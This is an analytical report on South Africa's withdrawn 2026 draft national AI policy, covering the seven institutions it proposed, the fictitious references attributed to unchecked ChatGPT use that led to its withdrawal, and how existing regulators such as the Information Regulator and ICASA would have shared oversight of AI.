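# The institutions proposed in South Africa's withdrawn 2026 draft AI policy

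## The draft policy, its six pillars and its withdrawal

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) was an 86-page plan for encouraging and regulating artificial intelligence in South Africa. The department published it for comment on 10 April 2026, as Notice 3880 in Government Gazette 54477. The department proposed seven new bodies, including a commission to coordinate policy, a regulator to audit AI systems and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Sixteen days after publication, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft because its reference list contained works that did not exist, and none of the seven bodies was created.

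### What a draft policy is

Malatsi published the draft under section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, which gives the President and Cabinet the power to develop and implement national policy. Parliament holds the separate power to make national law. A final AI policy would have committed the government politically and set goals for departments, but it would not have bound a bank, a hospital or a software company. Officials could not have used it to fine anyone or demand a company's records. They would have needed an Act of Parliament, or regulations made by a minister or regulator under an Act. The executive can set up some bodies without new legislation, such as a unit inside a department or a non-profit company under ordinary company law. These bodies can advise, convene meetings and publish, but they cannot force anyone to comply.

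In section 3.3, the department called the policy "the foundational basis for creating AI regulations and potentially future AI legislation", and in section 9.4.1.1 it listed legislation only as an option for sectors where it might be appropriate. Elsewhere the wording is much firmer. The policy's guidelines "must be followed" (section 4), developers "are obligated" to provide explainable outputs (section 7.1), and the seven bodies "would be established because of this policy" (section 4.6). Taken literally, that last phrase is wrong for any body with powers over the public, because Parliament would have had to create those powers later, in an Act that nobody had yet drafted.

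In an explanatory note at the front of the draft, which was issued for comment, the department called the text "a work-in-progress" and a "point of departure". It said it had deliberately left some wording open so that industry and specialists could help settle the definitions. Some of the gaps in the proposals are therefore deliberate. But the department's own example of open wording was the phrase "establish guidelines/standards", which is a much smaller gap than leaving open the legal form of a regulator or the income of a compensation fund.

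The draft took about two years to prepare and grew out of the South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework of August 2024, on which the department received 32 submissions. Of the 67 entries in the draft's reference list, 28 are submissions on that framework, from bodies including Microsoft, Huawei, the City of Cape Town, the state electricity company Eskom, the South African Insurance Association and the Information Regulator, which enforces the country's data protection law. The department also consulted other parts of government through the Cabinet's clusters, which are groups of departments with related work. Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the gazette notice cites that decision together with a special sitting on 1 April. Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April, and the public had until 10 June to respond.

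### The six pillars and the seven bodies

Section 9 takes up nearly half of the draft and sets out the department's plans under six "strategic pillars". Each pillar has two or three "building blocks", fourteen in all, and each block ends with a list of things for the government to do.

1. Capacity and Talent Development. Schools, colleges and universities would teach AI, and workers in threatened trades would retrain. The state would invest in supercomputers, data centres and wider internet access.
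2. AI for Inclusive Growth and Job Creation. Startups and small firms would get grants, tax breaks and "sandboxes", which are trials of new products under a regulator's eye. Legal exemptions would let the government buy from them directly.
3. Responsible Governance. This pillar deals with the security of AI systems, the protection of personal data under the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), and a code of conduct for AI professionals.
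4. Ethical and Inclusive AI. Stricter rules would apply to high-risk AI, such as systems that control water or power supplies, though the department set no exact test for what counts. Developers would test their systems for bias.
5. Cultural Preservation and International Integration. AI tools would record indigenous languages, music and art, and translate between the 12 official languages. South African rules would follow international and African Union standards.
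6. Human-Centred Deployment. People would keep control of critical decisions, and organisations would have to tell individuals in plain language when an AI system affected them. The government would also use AI in its own services.

The full list of new bodies is in section 4.6, not section 9. The pillars repeat most of its entries, often word for word.

| Body in section 4.6 | Task, in brief | Place in the pillars | Among the objectives in section 4.2(c)? |
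|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or National AI Office | Coordinate policy and implementation | Pillar 4, section 9.4.1.1 | Yes |
| AI Ethics Board | Oversee ethics, including bias and privacy | Pillar 4, section 9.4.1.1 | Yes |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit, certify | Pillar 4, section 9.4.1.1 | Yes |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Hear challenges to AI-driven decisions | Pillar 4, section 9.4.1.1 | No |
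| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate for harm where liability is hard to determine | Pillar 3, section 9.3.1.1 | No |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance safety science, write guidelines | Pillar 3, section 9.3.1.1 | No |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Monitor service delivery | Pillar 6, section 9.6.3.1, by function only | No |

Some of the institutions appear in odd places in the draft. The Superfund and the Safety Institute are sub-points of an item about misinformation, deepfakes and defamatory AI, although neither has any special connection with those problems. In section 9.6.3.1, the department did not name the monitoring centre and wrote only of "infrastructure, centres and systems" for monitoring services. A reader who went straight to the pillars could easily miss that this was meant to be an institution.

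The department's lists of proposed bodies also differ between sections. Section 4.6 lists seven, but the objectives in section 4.2 include only the Commission, the Ethics Board and the Authority. Section 4.7 names the Commission, the Ethics Board and an "AI Regulatory Council", which is presumably the Authority under another name. It also adds a National AI Regulatory Forum, absent from section 4.6, in which existing regulators would meet under the department's coordination.

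Press and legal commentary therefore listed different bodies. A report on the news portal GMX named the same three as section 4.2, as examples. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists four, adding the Ombudsperson, and treats the Superfund separately. The Daily News (2026) listed six, omitting only the monitoring centre. These are different selections from the same version of the text. Only section 4.6 lists all seven together, so seven is the right count of what the department proposed to establish there.

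### The fictitious references

Article One, a public benefit organisation, made the first public challenge to the references. It had already asked Malatsi to extend the comment period, partly because the proposed institutions were so significant. *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, a GroundUp article by the writer of Article One's letters, says that days after the first letter, word came that someone had found a fictitious journal in the reference list, and that a closer look turned up six sources that did not exist. Article One wrote to the minister about the six on 24 April, according to the technology news site MyBroadband.

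The following day came News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), the report that made the matter a scandal. A "hallucination" in this sense is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces, and invented academic references are a familiar kind. News24's reporters went through all 67 entries and asked journal editors about some of them. They printed five examples:

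- The reporters found no evidence that the *AI Policy Journal*, the supposed home of a 2023 article on regulating AI, exists at all.
- The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* said that the journal had never published the article on legal frameworks that the list attributed to it.
- The editor-in-chief of *AI & Society* could not locate an article on ethics in emerging economies.
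- The managing editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* confirmed that an article on social justice did not exist.
- An article on digital rights was missing from the issue of the *Journal of African Law* in which it was supposed to have appeared.

The articles were not real. GMX reported that the journals were real, which is correct for four of the five.

News24 put the number of false entries at "at least six" and said it could not establish an exact figure. Article One also found six. In later coverage of the department's investigation, ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) gives six as a maximum, with "as many as six". Nobody appears to have published a full check of the list that would rule out a seventh. Six is about 9 per cent of the 67 entries, or about 15 per cent of the 39 that remain after excluding the 28 submissions, which are not presented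 as published research. DLA Piper gave the proportion as at least 10 per cent of the academic references.

For about a day, the department played down the problem, telling News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance or integrity of the policy. *Withdraw AI policy, Malatsi told, as fake citations row grows* (McLeod, 2026) reports that by 26 April politicians from several parties wanted the draft withdrawn. Malatsi withdrew it that evening. In a statement carried by the government news agency SAnews in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's credibility. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

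A month later, on 26 May, Malatsi and his officials had to explain themselves to Parliament's communications committee. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of the hearing. By then, the department had suspended two officials as a precaution. The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that both had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document and that neither had disclosed it during drafting. Malatsi said his department learned of the problem only through News24's reporting, although Article One had sent him its letter the day before.

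Jordan-Dyani also said the references came from a Chilean document, translated from Spanish, that officials had used as background. When the committee's chairperson pressed her on whether the false entries had come from it, she would not confirm this because the investigation was still under way. Of the five titles that News24 printed, four mention South Africa and the fifth mentions Africa. A Chilean document might have supplied a pattern for the list, but it is an unlikely source for invented articles on South African law and ethics. Undisclosed use of a chatbot is a simpler explanation.

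### From announcement to legal withdrawal

Malatsi's statement of 26 April ended the draft politically, but the gazette notice and its formal invitation to comment still stood. Cabinet had approved the draft's publication, and on 5 June the Minister in the Presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, announced that it had also agreed to the withdrawal. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports her explanation that reworking the policy would let it achieve "its intended goals" and set national standards for the ethical use of AI.

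Malatsi had signed the formal notice the day before, on 4 June. It appeared on 12 June as the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), Notice 3978 in Government Gazette 54840. The two-sentence notice withdraws Notice 3880 and the draft "in its entirety", with effect from the date of publication. The comment period was to end on 10 June, so formally it ran in full and the draft lapsed two days later.

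Nothing has yet replaced the withdrawn draft. An official said the public will not see a new one before March 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). In November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, 2026, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*).

### What the references supported

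Judging by its footnotes, the draft's proposals do not seem to have relied on the false references. Of the 24 footnotes, the first 22 belong to the definitions of artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning in section 1.5. The next gives the origin of a forecasting method in section 3.4, and the last gives the source of a quotation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development near the start of section 4. There are no footnotes from section 4.1 to the end. The five false entries that News24 printed appear only in the list at the back, with no footnote linking them to any sentence in the draft.

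Sections 4.6 and 4.7, which propose the institutions, therefore did not draw on those invented articles, and they showed no sign of drawing on real ones either. The department named the Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured on the roads, as the model for the Superfund, but cited no study of how that fund works or what it costs. It had 32 submissions on the 2024 framework but did not link any of the seven bodies to them. The department may have had good reasons for wanting each body, and the submissions may contain some, but readers could not tell from the draft.

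The department's first reply to News24 was correct in a narrow sense, because deleting the false entries would not change the text of any proposal, but that does little to defend the proposals. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University who helped News24 check the list, expected doubts about the references to spread to the credibility of the whole document. The better reason to doubt the proposed institutions is that the draft cites no evidence for them, which would be true even if every entry in the list were genuine.

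## What existing regulators were to do

South Africa has no AI Act, but several of its regulators already have legal powers over the companies and government departments that use AI. The draft from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gives most of these regulators a role in overseeing AI, and also proposes new bodies to do similar work. Section 4.5 assigns tasks to the Information Regulator and the South African Human Rights Commission. Section 4.7 assigns a much longer list to ICASA, which regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and postal services, and covers the Competition Commission and the financial regulators in a few words each.

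*South Africa* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bowmans, noted that the draft was not binding law. Existing regulators would therefore have had to work with the Acts they already enforced, and the new bodies can be judged against what those Acts cover.

### Section 71 of POPIA

POPIA is the closest thing South Africa has to a law on AI. It governs the use of personal information, which means information about an identifiable person or company. Section 71 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013) deals with automated decisions. An organisation may not subject someone to a decision if all of the following are true:

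- The decision has legal consequences for them or affects them to a substantial degree.
- It rests solely on the automated processing of personal information.
- The processing is meant to produce a profile of them, covering matters such as creditworthiness, performance at work, health, location or conduct.

A computer that turns down a loan application because of the applicant's credit profile meets all three conditions. Lenders can still use such systems, because section 71 has an exception for decisions connected with a contract. If the bank's computer approves the loan, the applicant's request has been met and the bank has no further duty to them under this section. If it refuses, the bank must have "appropriate measures" in place to protect the applicant's interests. It must let the applicant make representations about the decision and explain enough of the "underlying logic" of the processing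 for them to do so. Section 71 also exempts decisions governed by a law or an industry code of conduct, if that law or code contains suitable protections.

The right to make representations is weak, because section 71 of POPIA does not require a human to read them or the bank to reconsider. Leipsig's *Regulating automated decision-making* compares POPIA with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which goes further. Under Article 22 of that regulation, someone in a similar position can contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

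The word "solely" is a bigger limitation. If a bank employee approves each of the computer's recommendations, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated, and section 71 does not specify how much thought the employee must give it. Many AI systems advise a person who then decides, so many of the decisions that worry people may fall outside the section. POPIA does not cover systems that use no personal information, which would include much of the software that controls water and power supplies, uses the department considered high-risk. Section 6 also excludes police work on preventing and investigating crime, to the extent that other legislation provides adequate safeguards, although the department considered law enforcement high-risk too.

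In section 9.6.2.1, the department called section 71 "a useful tool for ensuring explainability and transparency", but it proposed no amendment to close these gaps. The plain-language notices it wanted would have covered decisions that a person had approved, and section 71 was the obvious place to make the notices compulsory.

### The Information Regulator's powers

The Information Regulator, an independent body that answers to the National Assembly, enforces POPIA and the Promotion of Access to Information Act. A breach of section 71 of POPIA counts as an "interference" with personal information. Anyone may complain to the Regulator about a breach, and it can also open an investigation itself. Its investigators can summon witnesses, compel evidence on oath as the High Court can, and search premises with a warrant. After an investigation, the Regulator may refer the case to its Enforcement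 Committee, which makes a finding and recommends what to do.

A successful case usually leads to an enforcement notice, which can order an organisation to take particular steps or to stop processing the information. Ignoring the notice is an offence and can bring an administrative fine of up to R10 million. The organisation has 30 days to appeal to the High Court, and an appeal normally suspends the notice.

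Someone refused credit by a computer can already complain to a regulator with real powers. The proposed AI Ombudsperson would have offered another place to complain.

Under POPIA, the Information Regulator can also issue codes of conduct that bind a whole industry, a power the department did not mention in this context. A code can set the protections for automated decisions under section 71. A code for lenders could, for example, require a person to review every contested refusal. Issuing one would require consultation with the industry, but no new Act or institution.

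A recent case shows how hard the Information Regulator's ordinary powers can be to use. On its own initiative, the regulator examined the Department of Basic Education's practice of letting newspapers publish the results of matric, the final school examination. It decided that the practice broke POPIA and issued an enforcement notice to stop it. The department appealed and won, with costs. According to the Information Regulator's *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026), the court found that the manner of publication did not involve personally identifiable information. Lifestyle and Tech's *South Africa data protection recent developments and enforcement trends* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the regulator was asking the High Court for leave to appeal.

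A newer case concerns the eThekwini municipality, which governs Durban. In February 2026 the Madlanga Commission, a judicial inquiry into alleged corruption in the criminal justice system, referred concerns that a former city manager had processed personal information unlawfully. Polity's *The regulator is watching* (2026) reports that the Information Regulator has finished investigating and sent the matter to its Enforcement Committee. Neither case tests section 71, so AI developers and banks cannot learn from them how the Regulator interprets the word "solely".

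### What the Information Regulator can afford

The Information Regulator has a budget of R140.3 million for 2026/27, of which R108 million is for pay. Its POPIA programme, which handles complaints, monitoring and data breaches, gets R22.4 million. Of that, R21.4 million is for salaries, leaving less than R1 million for other running costs. The law firm Michalsons (2025) estimated that the regulator had about 100 staff in early 2025. Two of its leadership seats were vacant in June 2026, according to Parliament of South Africa's *Justice Committee recommends two candidates Information Regulator* (2026).

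Data breaches alone could keep an office the size of the Information Regulator busy. Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026) reports more than 1,220 notifications between 1 April and the end of August 2026, and a forecast of over 3,000 for the full financial year. The Regulator has no call centre, regional offices or automated case management system. It lists among its weaknesses a shortage of ICT capacity and a "lack of capacity to keep up with the pace of technological advancements". Its members dealt with all of the Enforcement Committee's recommendations on time in 2024/25, but the target for 2026/27 is 40 per cent.

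Burger-Smidt (2026), in *South Africa's Information Regulator*, sees a firmer approach to enforcement in the plan presented to MPs in May. The regulator may well intend this, but its budget grew by only 3.4 per cent this year, after a 22.4 per cent rise the year before.

The department wanted to add to the Information Regulator's workload. In section 4.5 it asked the regulator to ensure that AI systems complied with POPIA, which the regulator already had to do. In section 9.3.1.1 it also wanted to "strengthen the work of the Information Regulator" against misinformation and disinformation. POPIA gives no general power over false statements, and a false story about a politician or a vaccine may contain no protected information. Parliament would have had to extend the regulator's mandate, and the department proposed no funding for this.

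The Information Regulator's history also shows how long it can take to set up a new statutory body. The President signed POPIA in November 2013 and appointed the regulator's first members in December 2016. The sections on complaints and enforcement came into force only in July 2020. The Treasury listed the regulator as a public entity in March 2024, which was supposed to separate it from the Department of Justice, but according to its 2026/27 plan it still relies on that department's systems. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies planned to fully implement AI regulation in 2027/28.

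### What section 4.7 would have added to ICASA's job

ICASA licenses broadcasters and telecommunications operators, manages the radio spectrum, makes regulations for its sectors and hears complaints against licensees. Section 192 of the Constitution requires an independent authority to regulate broadcasting in the public interest and to ensure fairness and a diversity of views. ICASA's independence in telecommunications and postal services comes instead from the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa Act of 2000, which Parliament could amend by an ordinary majority.

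Under the Electronic Communications Act of 2005, the communications minister can make policy for the sector, and ICASA must consider it. The minister cannot give ICASA new legal powers through such policy. Section 4.7 of the draft claims a larger effect than this, stating that the policy "actively repositions" ICASA for "an AI-driven regulatory future".

ICASA already had the power to do some of what the department proposed. The table compares the main additions with the two Acts just mentioned.

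| Addition in section 4.7 | Would ICASA have needed a new law? |
|---|---|
| Fairness in content recommendation | Yes, for most of the problem. It can regulate licensed broadcasters, but YouTube, Netflix and TikTok hold no broadcasting licence. |
| Fairness in network management | Probably not. Network operators are licensees, and ICASA can make regulations for them. |
| Fairness in advertising | Yes, for online advertising. Broadcasters already have to follow the advertising industry's code. |
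| Algorithmic impact assessments for licensees' high-risk systems | Possibly not, if ICASA could tie the duty to its existing powers over licensees. A clear power in the Act would be safer. |
| Technical standards for AI in networks and spectrum management | Mostly not. It already sets equipment standards and manages spectrum. |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Not for trials that existing exemptions allow. It would need one to suspend a duty in an Act, or to run trials in other sectors. |

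An algorithmic impact assessment is a study of whom an automated system might harm, and how. For a mobile operator, it might cover software that decides which customers get credit or which traffic to slow when the network is busy. These assessments are probably the most useful item on the list, because ICASA knows the operators and already collects information from them. But ICASA would have had to define "high-risk" itself before it could ask for an assessment.

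The proposal is weakest on content recommendation. A television channel broadcasts the same programme to everyone, so it has little need for a recommendation algorithm. The services that depend on such algorithms are mostly online platforms, many of them foreign, which ICASA does not license. Because the department limited ICASA's role to AI "in its domain" and did not propose widening that domain, the rule would not have covered the companies to which it was most relevant.

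The department also wanted ICASA to carry out algorithmic audits and work with the Information Regulator on data protection. A mobile operator could then have faced an ICASA audit, a POPIA investigation and a further audit from the proposed AI Regulatory Authority over one system. Section 4.7 does not specify which of them would go first or whose finding would prevail. ICASA would be "capacitated" for the new work, but the department gave no figure. ICASA's money comes largely from Parliament through the department's own budget, so the department would have had to find the funds for ICASA's larger role.

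### The National AI Regulatory Forum

To address overlap, the department proposed a National AI Regulatory Forum, which it would coordinate. Section 4.7 lists seven participants. Five are regulators: ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the South African Reserve Bank and the Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The others are the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, and the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition.

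| Body | Task in AI oversight, according to the draft | On the Forum's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Information Regulator | Data protection and privacy | Yes |
| ICASA | AI in digital infrastructure and broadcasting | Yes |
| Competition Commission | Fairness in digital markets | Yes |
| Reserve Bank and FSCA | AI in financial technology | Yes |
| CSIR | Research and technical expertise | Yes |
| Trade department | None stated in section 4.7 | Yes |
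| Human Rights Commission | Monitor AI for compliance with human rights law, address bias | No |
| AI Regulatory Authority (proposed) | Monitor compliance, audit, certify | No |
| Environmental Management Inspectorate | None stated, but named in section 9.4.1.1 as relevant | No |

Section 4.5 gave the Human Rights Commission the task of addressing bias in AI systems, but the department surprisingly left it out of the meeting where regulators would agree on how to do that. The Commission is an independent constitutional body that can investigate human rights violations and seek redress. It can also take discrimination cases to the Equality Courts, which matters for AI because a biased hiring or lending system may discriminate even when it handles personal information lawfully.

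It is even stranger that the list of Forum members in section 4.7 leaves out the Authority, which was to be the only regulator devoted to AI. Deneys (2026), a law firm writing for the financial sector, counted "the proposed new AI bodies" among the regulators that the Forum would bring together. That design would have been sensible, but it does not match the list. TechCentral reproduced the seven names correctly.

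The list also omits two regulators in areas the department itself prioritised. One is the National Credit Regulator, which supervises lenders, although the department named credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. The National Credit Act already entitles consumers to written reasons when a lender refuses them credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The other is the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority, which regulates medical devices, including some software. Health care was one of the draft's three critical sectors.

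The Forum would have been easy to set up, because officials can meet without an Act, but it is less clear what it could have decided. The department promised "joint compliance protocols, shared audit infrastructure, and cross-sector task teams", but specified no chair, secretariat, budget or rule for settling disagreements. The Constitution protects the independence of the Reserve Bank and, for broadcasting, of ICASA, so the department could not have given either of them orders. A forum that cannot bind its members can still prevent duplicate investigations if they cooperate. POPIA already requires some limited coordination of this kind. Under section 78, when a complaint belongs more properly with another regulator, the Information Regulator must consult that regulator and may refer the complaint to it.

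The department would have needed staff for the coordination. ITWeb (2026) reported that the department planned to grow from 307 to 338 people by 2028/29. The 31 additional posts were for the whole department, which also handles broadband, broadcasting policy and the Post Office.

### What financial and competition regulators have done

The financial regulators began studying AI before the draft policy was published. In November 2025 the FSCA and the Prudential Authority, the part of the Reserve Bank that supervises banks and insurers, published a joint study of AI in the financial sector, based on a survey of about 2,100 institutions. Just over half of the banks that responded used AI, compared with fewer than one in ten insurers. The study created no new rules, but it gave the regulators figures on who was using AI and for what, which the department lacked when it wrote the draft.

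Financial regulators also have binding rules that apply to AI along with other software, such as a joint standard on cybersecurity for financial institutions that took effect in June 2025. Since 2020 they have run a shared sandbox through the Intergovernmental Fintech Working Group. The department did not mention this sandbox, although it was already a working example, in one sector, of the "shared regulatory sandboxes" in section 4.7.

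The Competition Commission used its power to hold market inquiries to examine AI. Its inquiry into media and digital platforms, which published its final report in November 2025, covered AI chatbots as well as search engines and social media, because chatbots can answer readers' questions with material from news publishers and so keep readers off the publishers' sites. The inquiry ended with a Google support package for South African news media worth R688 million over five years. The Commission achieved this under existing competition law, but its concern was publishers' bargaining power rather than the safety or accuracy of chatbots' answers.

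### Whether existing regulators would have been enough

The first argument for relying on existing regulators is that they could act sooner than a new one. They already have offices, investigators and powers that courts recognise, while a replacement might take a long time to set up, judging by the Information Regulator's first decade. They also know their industries. A banking supervisor already understands lending, so it can judge whether a credit model is too risky more easily than a new AI office could. The department accepted some of this reasoning in section 9.4.1.1, where it asked the government to "utilize the current institutional frameworks effectively".

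A new body can also weaken existing regulators. The Information Regulator lists a separate proposal for a Cybersecurity Commission among the threats it faces, because its own programmes might lose priority. It also sees the proposal as an opportunity if Parliament were to add cybersecurity to the Information Regulator's mandate and increase its resources to match. The department's AI Regulatory Authority could also have weakened the Information Regulator by competing for staff. It would have needed people who understand both law and data, and the Information Regulator already loses such staff to better-paid jobs in the private sector.

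Each of these regulators covers only part of the problem. The Information Regulator can act only when personal information is involved, ICASA mostly needs a licensee, and the Competition Commission deals with markets. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, with a manager approving the ranking, might escape section 71 and would have no sector regulator on the Forum's list. The Human Rights Commission could take up a discrimination case, but usually only after the harm has happened. None of the five regulators on the list has a general duty to test AI systems before anyone uses them.

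The most common complaint about the existing regulators is that they have limited capacity, but this is a poor argument for creating new ones. TechCentral questioned how the government would fund seven new bodies when it struggles to resource those it has. If the Information Regulator cannot investigate algorithms because it lacks engineers, the cheapest remedy is to hire them there.

Gaps in the law are a better argument for a specialist body, but many of them are in POPIA, and Parliament could fix those by amending the act. The Information Regulator plans to send proposed amendments to the justice minister by the end of March 2027, partly to deal with AI. Removing or defining the word "solely" in POPIA would help more people than most of section 4.7. The department's case for a specialist body was strongest for AI that runs systems such as a power grid or a water works, because the danger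 there has nothing to do with personal information and amending POPIA would do little to address it.

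## The National AI Commission and the AI Ethics Board

Section 4.6 does not specify what kind of legal body the National AI Commission and the AI Ethics Board would be. This mattered less for the Commission, because officials can coordinate without any power over the public. The Ethics Board, however, was supposed to "enforce ethical governance", which would have required an Act.

### What the Commission would have done

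In section 4.6(a), the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies described the Commission as a "dedicated, standalone office" and also called it the National AI Office. The department justified the office by citing how quickly AI is developing. This is a reasonable argument, because section 8.4 scheduled a full review of the policy only every three years, unless a major change in technology or law forced an earlier one. Someone would have had to keep the policy current between reviews.

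But section 4.5(a) had already given the department much the same work.

| Commission, section 4.6(a) | Department, section 4.5(a) |
|---|---|
| Coordinate refinements to the policy and its further development | Lead the development of the policy and act as its custodian |
| Coordinate implementation | Lead implementation |
| Bring stakeholders together | Facilitate public-private partnerships and help resolve disagreements between sectors |
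| Monitor progress | Monitor the development of strategies for provinces, sectors and industries |

The department would "lead" and the Commission would "coordinate", but the department did not explain how these roles differed. If the health and finance authorities wanted different rules on how to explain an AI decision, for example, Section 4.5(a) would make the department responsible for finding a solution, and the Commission would have no stated role. The clearest addition in the Commission's entry is regular policy input from industry and civil society, which the department could have arranged itself.

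The draft contains other coordinating bodies. The department was to run the National AI Regulatory Forum, and section 8.1 includes a "coordinating facility" with independent oversight and civil society representation. The department did not specify whether this facility was the Commission, the Forum or something else. Working groups for each sector would also have written their own plans for implementing the policy.

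### The housing clause

At the end of the Commission's entry, the department added in brackets that some of the institutions listed below it could be "housed" in the office "through various arrangements". The department did not specify which ones, and all six of the other new bodies are listed below the Commission.

"Housed" could mean that the bodies would share a building and a payroll but make their own decisions, or that they would become divisions of the Commission, under its head. South Africa already has an arrangement somewhere between the two. The Universal Service and Access Agency manages the Universal Service and Access Fund, which pays for communications in poorly served areas, but the agency and the fund are separate public entities. If the Commission had hosted the Superfund in this way, the two would still have been separate legal bodies.

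The department therefore named seven bodies, but it might have needed fewer organisations to run them. If "some" meant as many as five of the six, only two would have remained. Michalsons counted five new bodies and Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy* (2026) listed six, but neither law firm mentioned the clause. The clause partly answers the objection that the state could not afford seven new bodies, since seven functions do not need separate finance departments, but the department gave no specific arrangement whose cost could have been estimated.

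Sharing management would have been a much bigger problem than sharing offices. The Commission was meant to get the policy implemented, and section 8.1 lists AI adoption rates as a possible measure of success. An Ethics Board inside the Commission might have had to oppose projects that its own managers wanted to count as progress. The Ombudsperson would have had a similar problem if someone complained about a system that colleagues in the same office had certified.

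### What the Ethics Board would have done

Section 4.6(b) gives the Ethics Board responsibility for bias, privacy and fairness. The board would also have used input from companies' own ethics boards when reviewing guidelines. The department planned to publish national AI guidelines in 2026/27 but did not state whether the Ethics Board would write them or only review them.

South African company law requires listed companies, state-owned companies and some other large firms to have a social and ethics committee, which could have supplied this input. These committees could have told the Board how AI systems fail in practice, which outsiders find hard to learn. But section 4.6(b) mentions no other source of input. A bank could have commented on the guidelines for credit scoring through its committee, but borrowers had no equivalent way to comment. A small startup would probably not have had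 a committee.

The Information Regulator and the Human Rights Commission already worked on the Board's three subjects. In section 9.3.3.1, the department also wanted to use two private organisations, the Institute of Directors and the Ethics Institute, to develop ethical standards. Section 7.1 gives the Ethics Board and the AI Regulatory Authority a joint role in monitoring compliance and conducting audits, but does not divide the work between them.

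An ethics board would have been most useful for practices that are lawful but objectionable. For example, an employer might use software to guess workers' moods from their voices, with their written consent. A regulator might find no breach, but a respected board could still advise employers against this and explain why. Giving advice is a more realistic job than enforcement for the kind of body the department described.

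### Public entity or non-profit company

The draft policy uses the same sentence to describe the legal form of both bodies. Each would be either a Schedule 3 public entity, described as a non-profit company "under government influence", or a "more independent" non-profit company with partial public funding, depending on "the relationship between the Board and the DCDT".

The meaning of "the Board" is clear in the Ethics Board's entry, but the Commission's entry uses the term without having mentioned a board. The sentence looks copied from the Ethics Board's entry, though the Commission might have had its own board of directors. It also uses the abbreviation "NPC", which the department spelled out as "Non-Profit Company" only in the later Ethics Board entry. If the sentence was copied, the department may never have considered separately what legal form would suit the Commission.

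Schedule 3 of the Public Finance Management Act of 1999 lists state bodies outside the departments, such as the Road Accident Fund, but not the major state companies, which are in Schedule 2. Under the Companies Act of 2008, a non-profit company must use its income and property for its stated purpose and cannot pay out profits. Because a body can be both a Schedule 3 body and a non-profit company, the choice was about how much control the state would have. The National Electronic Media Institute of South Africa, a training institute that reports to the same department, is both, for example.

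| | Schedule 3 public entity | Non-profit company with partial public funding |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | Usually a minister, under the body's own Act or its company rules | Whoever the company's founding document names, such as its members |
| Who pays? | Mostly Parliament, through a department's budget, or a levy set by law | The department pays part. Members, donors or customers pay the rest |
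| Who approves the budget? | The responsible minister | The directors, within the conditions of any grant |
| Who audits it? | The Auditor-General, or a private auditor if the Auditor-General opts out | A private auditor. The Auditor-General may also audit it if it receives money from the national budget |

The company with partial public funding looks more independent, but its independence would have depended on details that the department left out. A company that relies on one annual grant from a department may be reluctant to criticise that department. The Information Regulator is a public entity, but it has some protection from ministers because POPIA makes it accountable to the National Assembly. The department also described the Ethics Board inconsistently, promising an "independent" board in section 9.4.1.1 but listing a board under government influence as one of the two options in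 section 4.6(b).

The department also could not have settled the matter just by agreeing on a relationship with the Board. The Public Finance Management Act defines a national public entity by three main features: national legislation establishes it, the state funds it fully or substantially, and it is accountable to Parliament. The finance minister must list any body that fits this definition. The Act also requires a department to get the Treasury's written consent before it sets up a new entity, even a company.

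The department planned to start "institutional framework design" in 2026/27, the year after it expected to finalise the policy. Cabinet would therefore have approved the two bodies before the department had designed them.

### Whether a company can enforce ethics

South African courts require every use of public power to have a source in law. This principle of legality comes from the rule of law, a founding value in section 1 of the Constitution. In *Fedsure* (1998), the Constitutional Court held that the legislature and the executive may exercise only the powers that the law gives them. Registering a company allows it to own property, employ people, sign contracts and go to court, but gives it no authority over third parties. The department could not have given the company power to inspect AI systems by agreement either, because the department had no general power to inspect them itself.

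A non-profit company can enforce rules against people who have agreed to them. The Advertising Regulatory Board, a non-profit company, hears complaints about advertisements, and its members agree not to carry advertisements it rejects. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Appeal accepted that the board could assess a non-member's advertisement to guide its own members, although it could not order the non-member to do anything. This arrangement works because an advertiser usually needs someone else to publish the advertisement, whereas a bank that builds its own credit model can use it without anyone else's help.

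Suppose the Ethics Board, set up as an ordinary company, suspected that this credit model was unfair to applicants from certain townships. It could ask the bank for its test results, but the bank could refuse. It could also publish its suspicions, complain to the Information Regulator or bring a discrimination case in the Equality Court, which hears cases brought in the public interest. All of these steps could be useful, but charities and campaign groups can already take them.

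The Board would have had more influence over the state's suppliers. Departments could have written its guidelines into their contracts and acted against a supplier that broke them. This would have covered software that a hospital or a welfare office bought, but not a private employer's hiring system.

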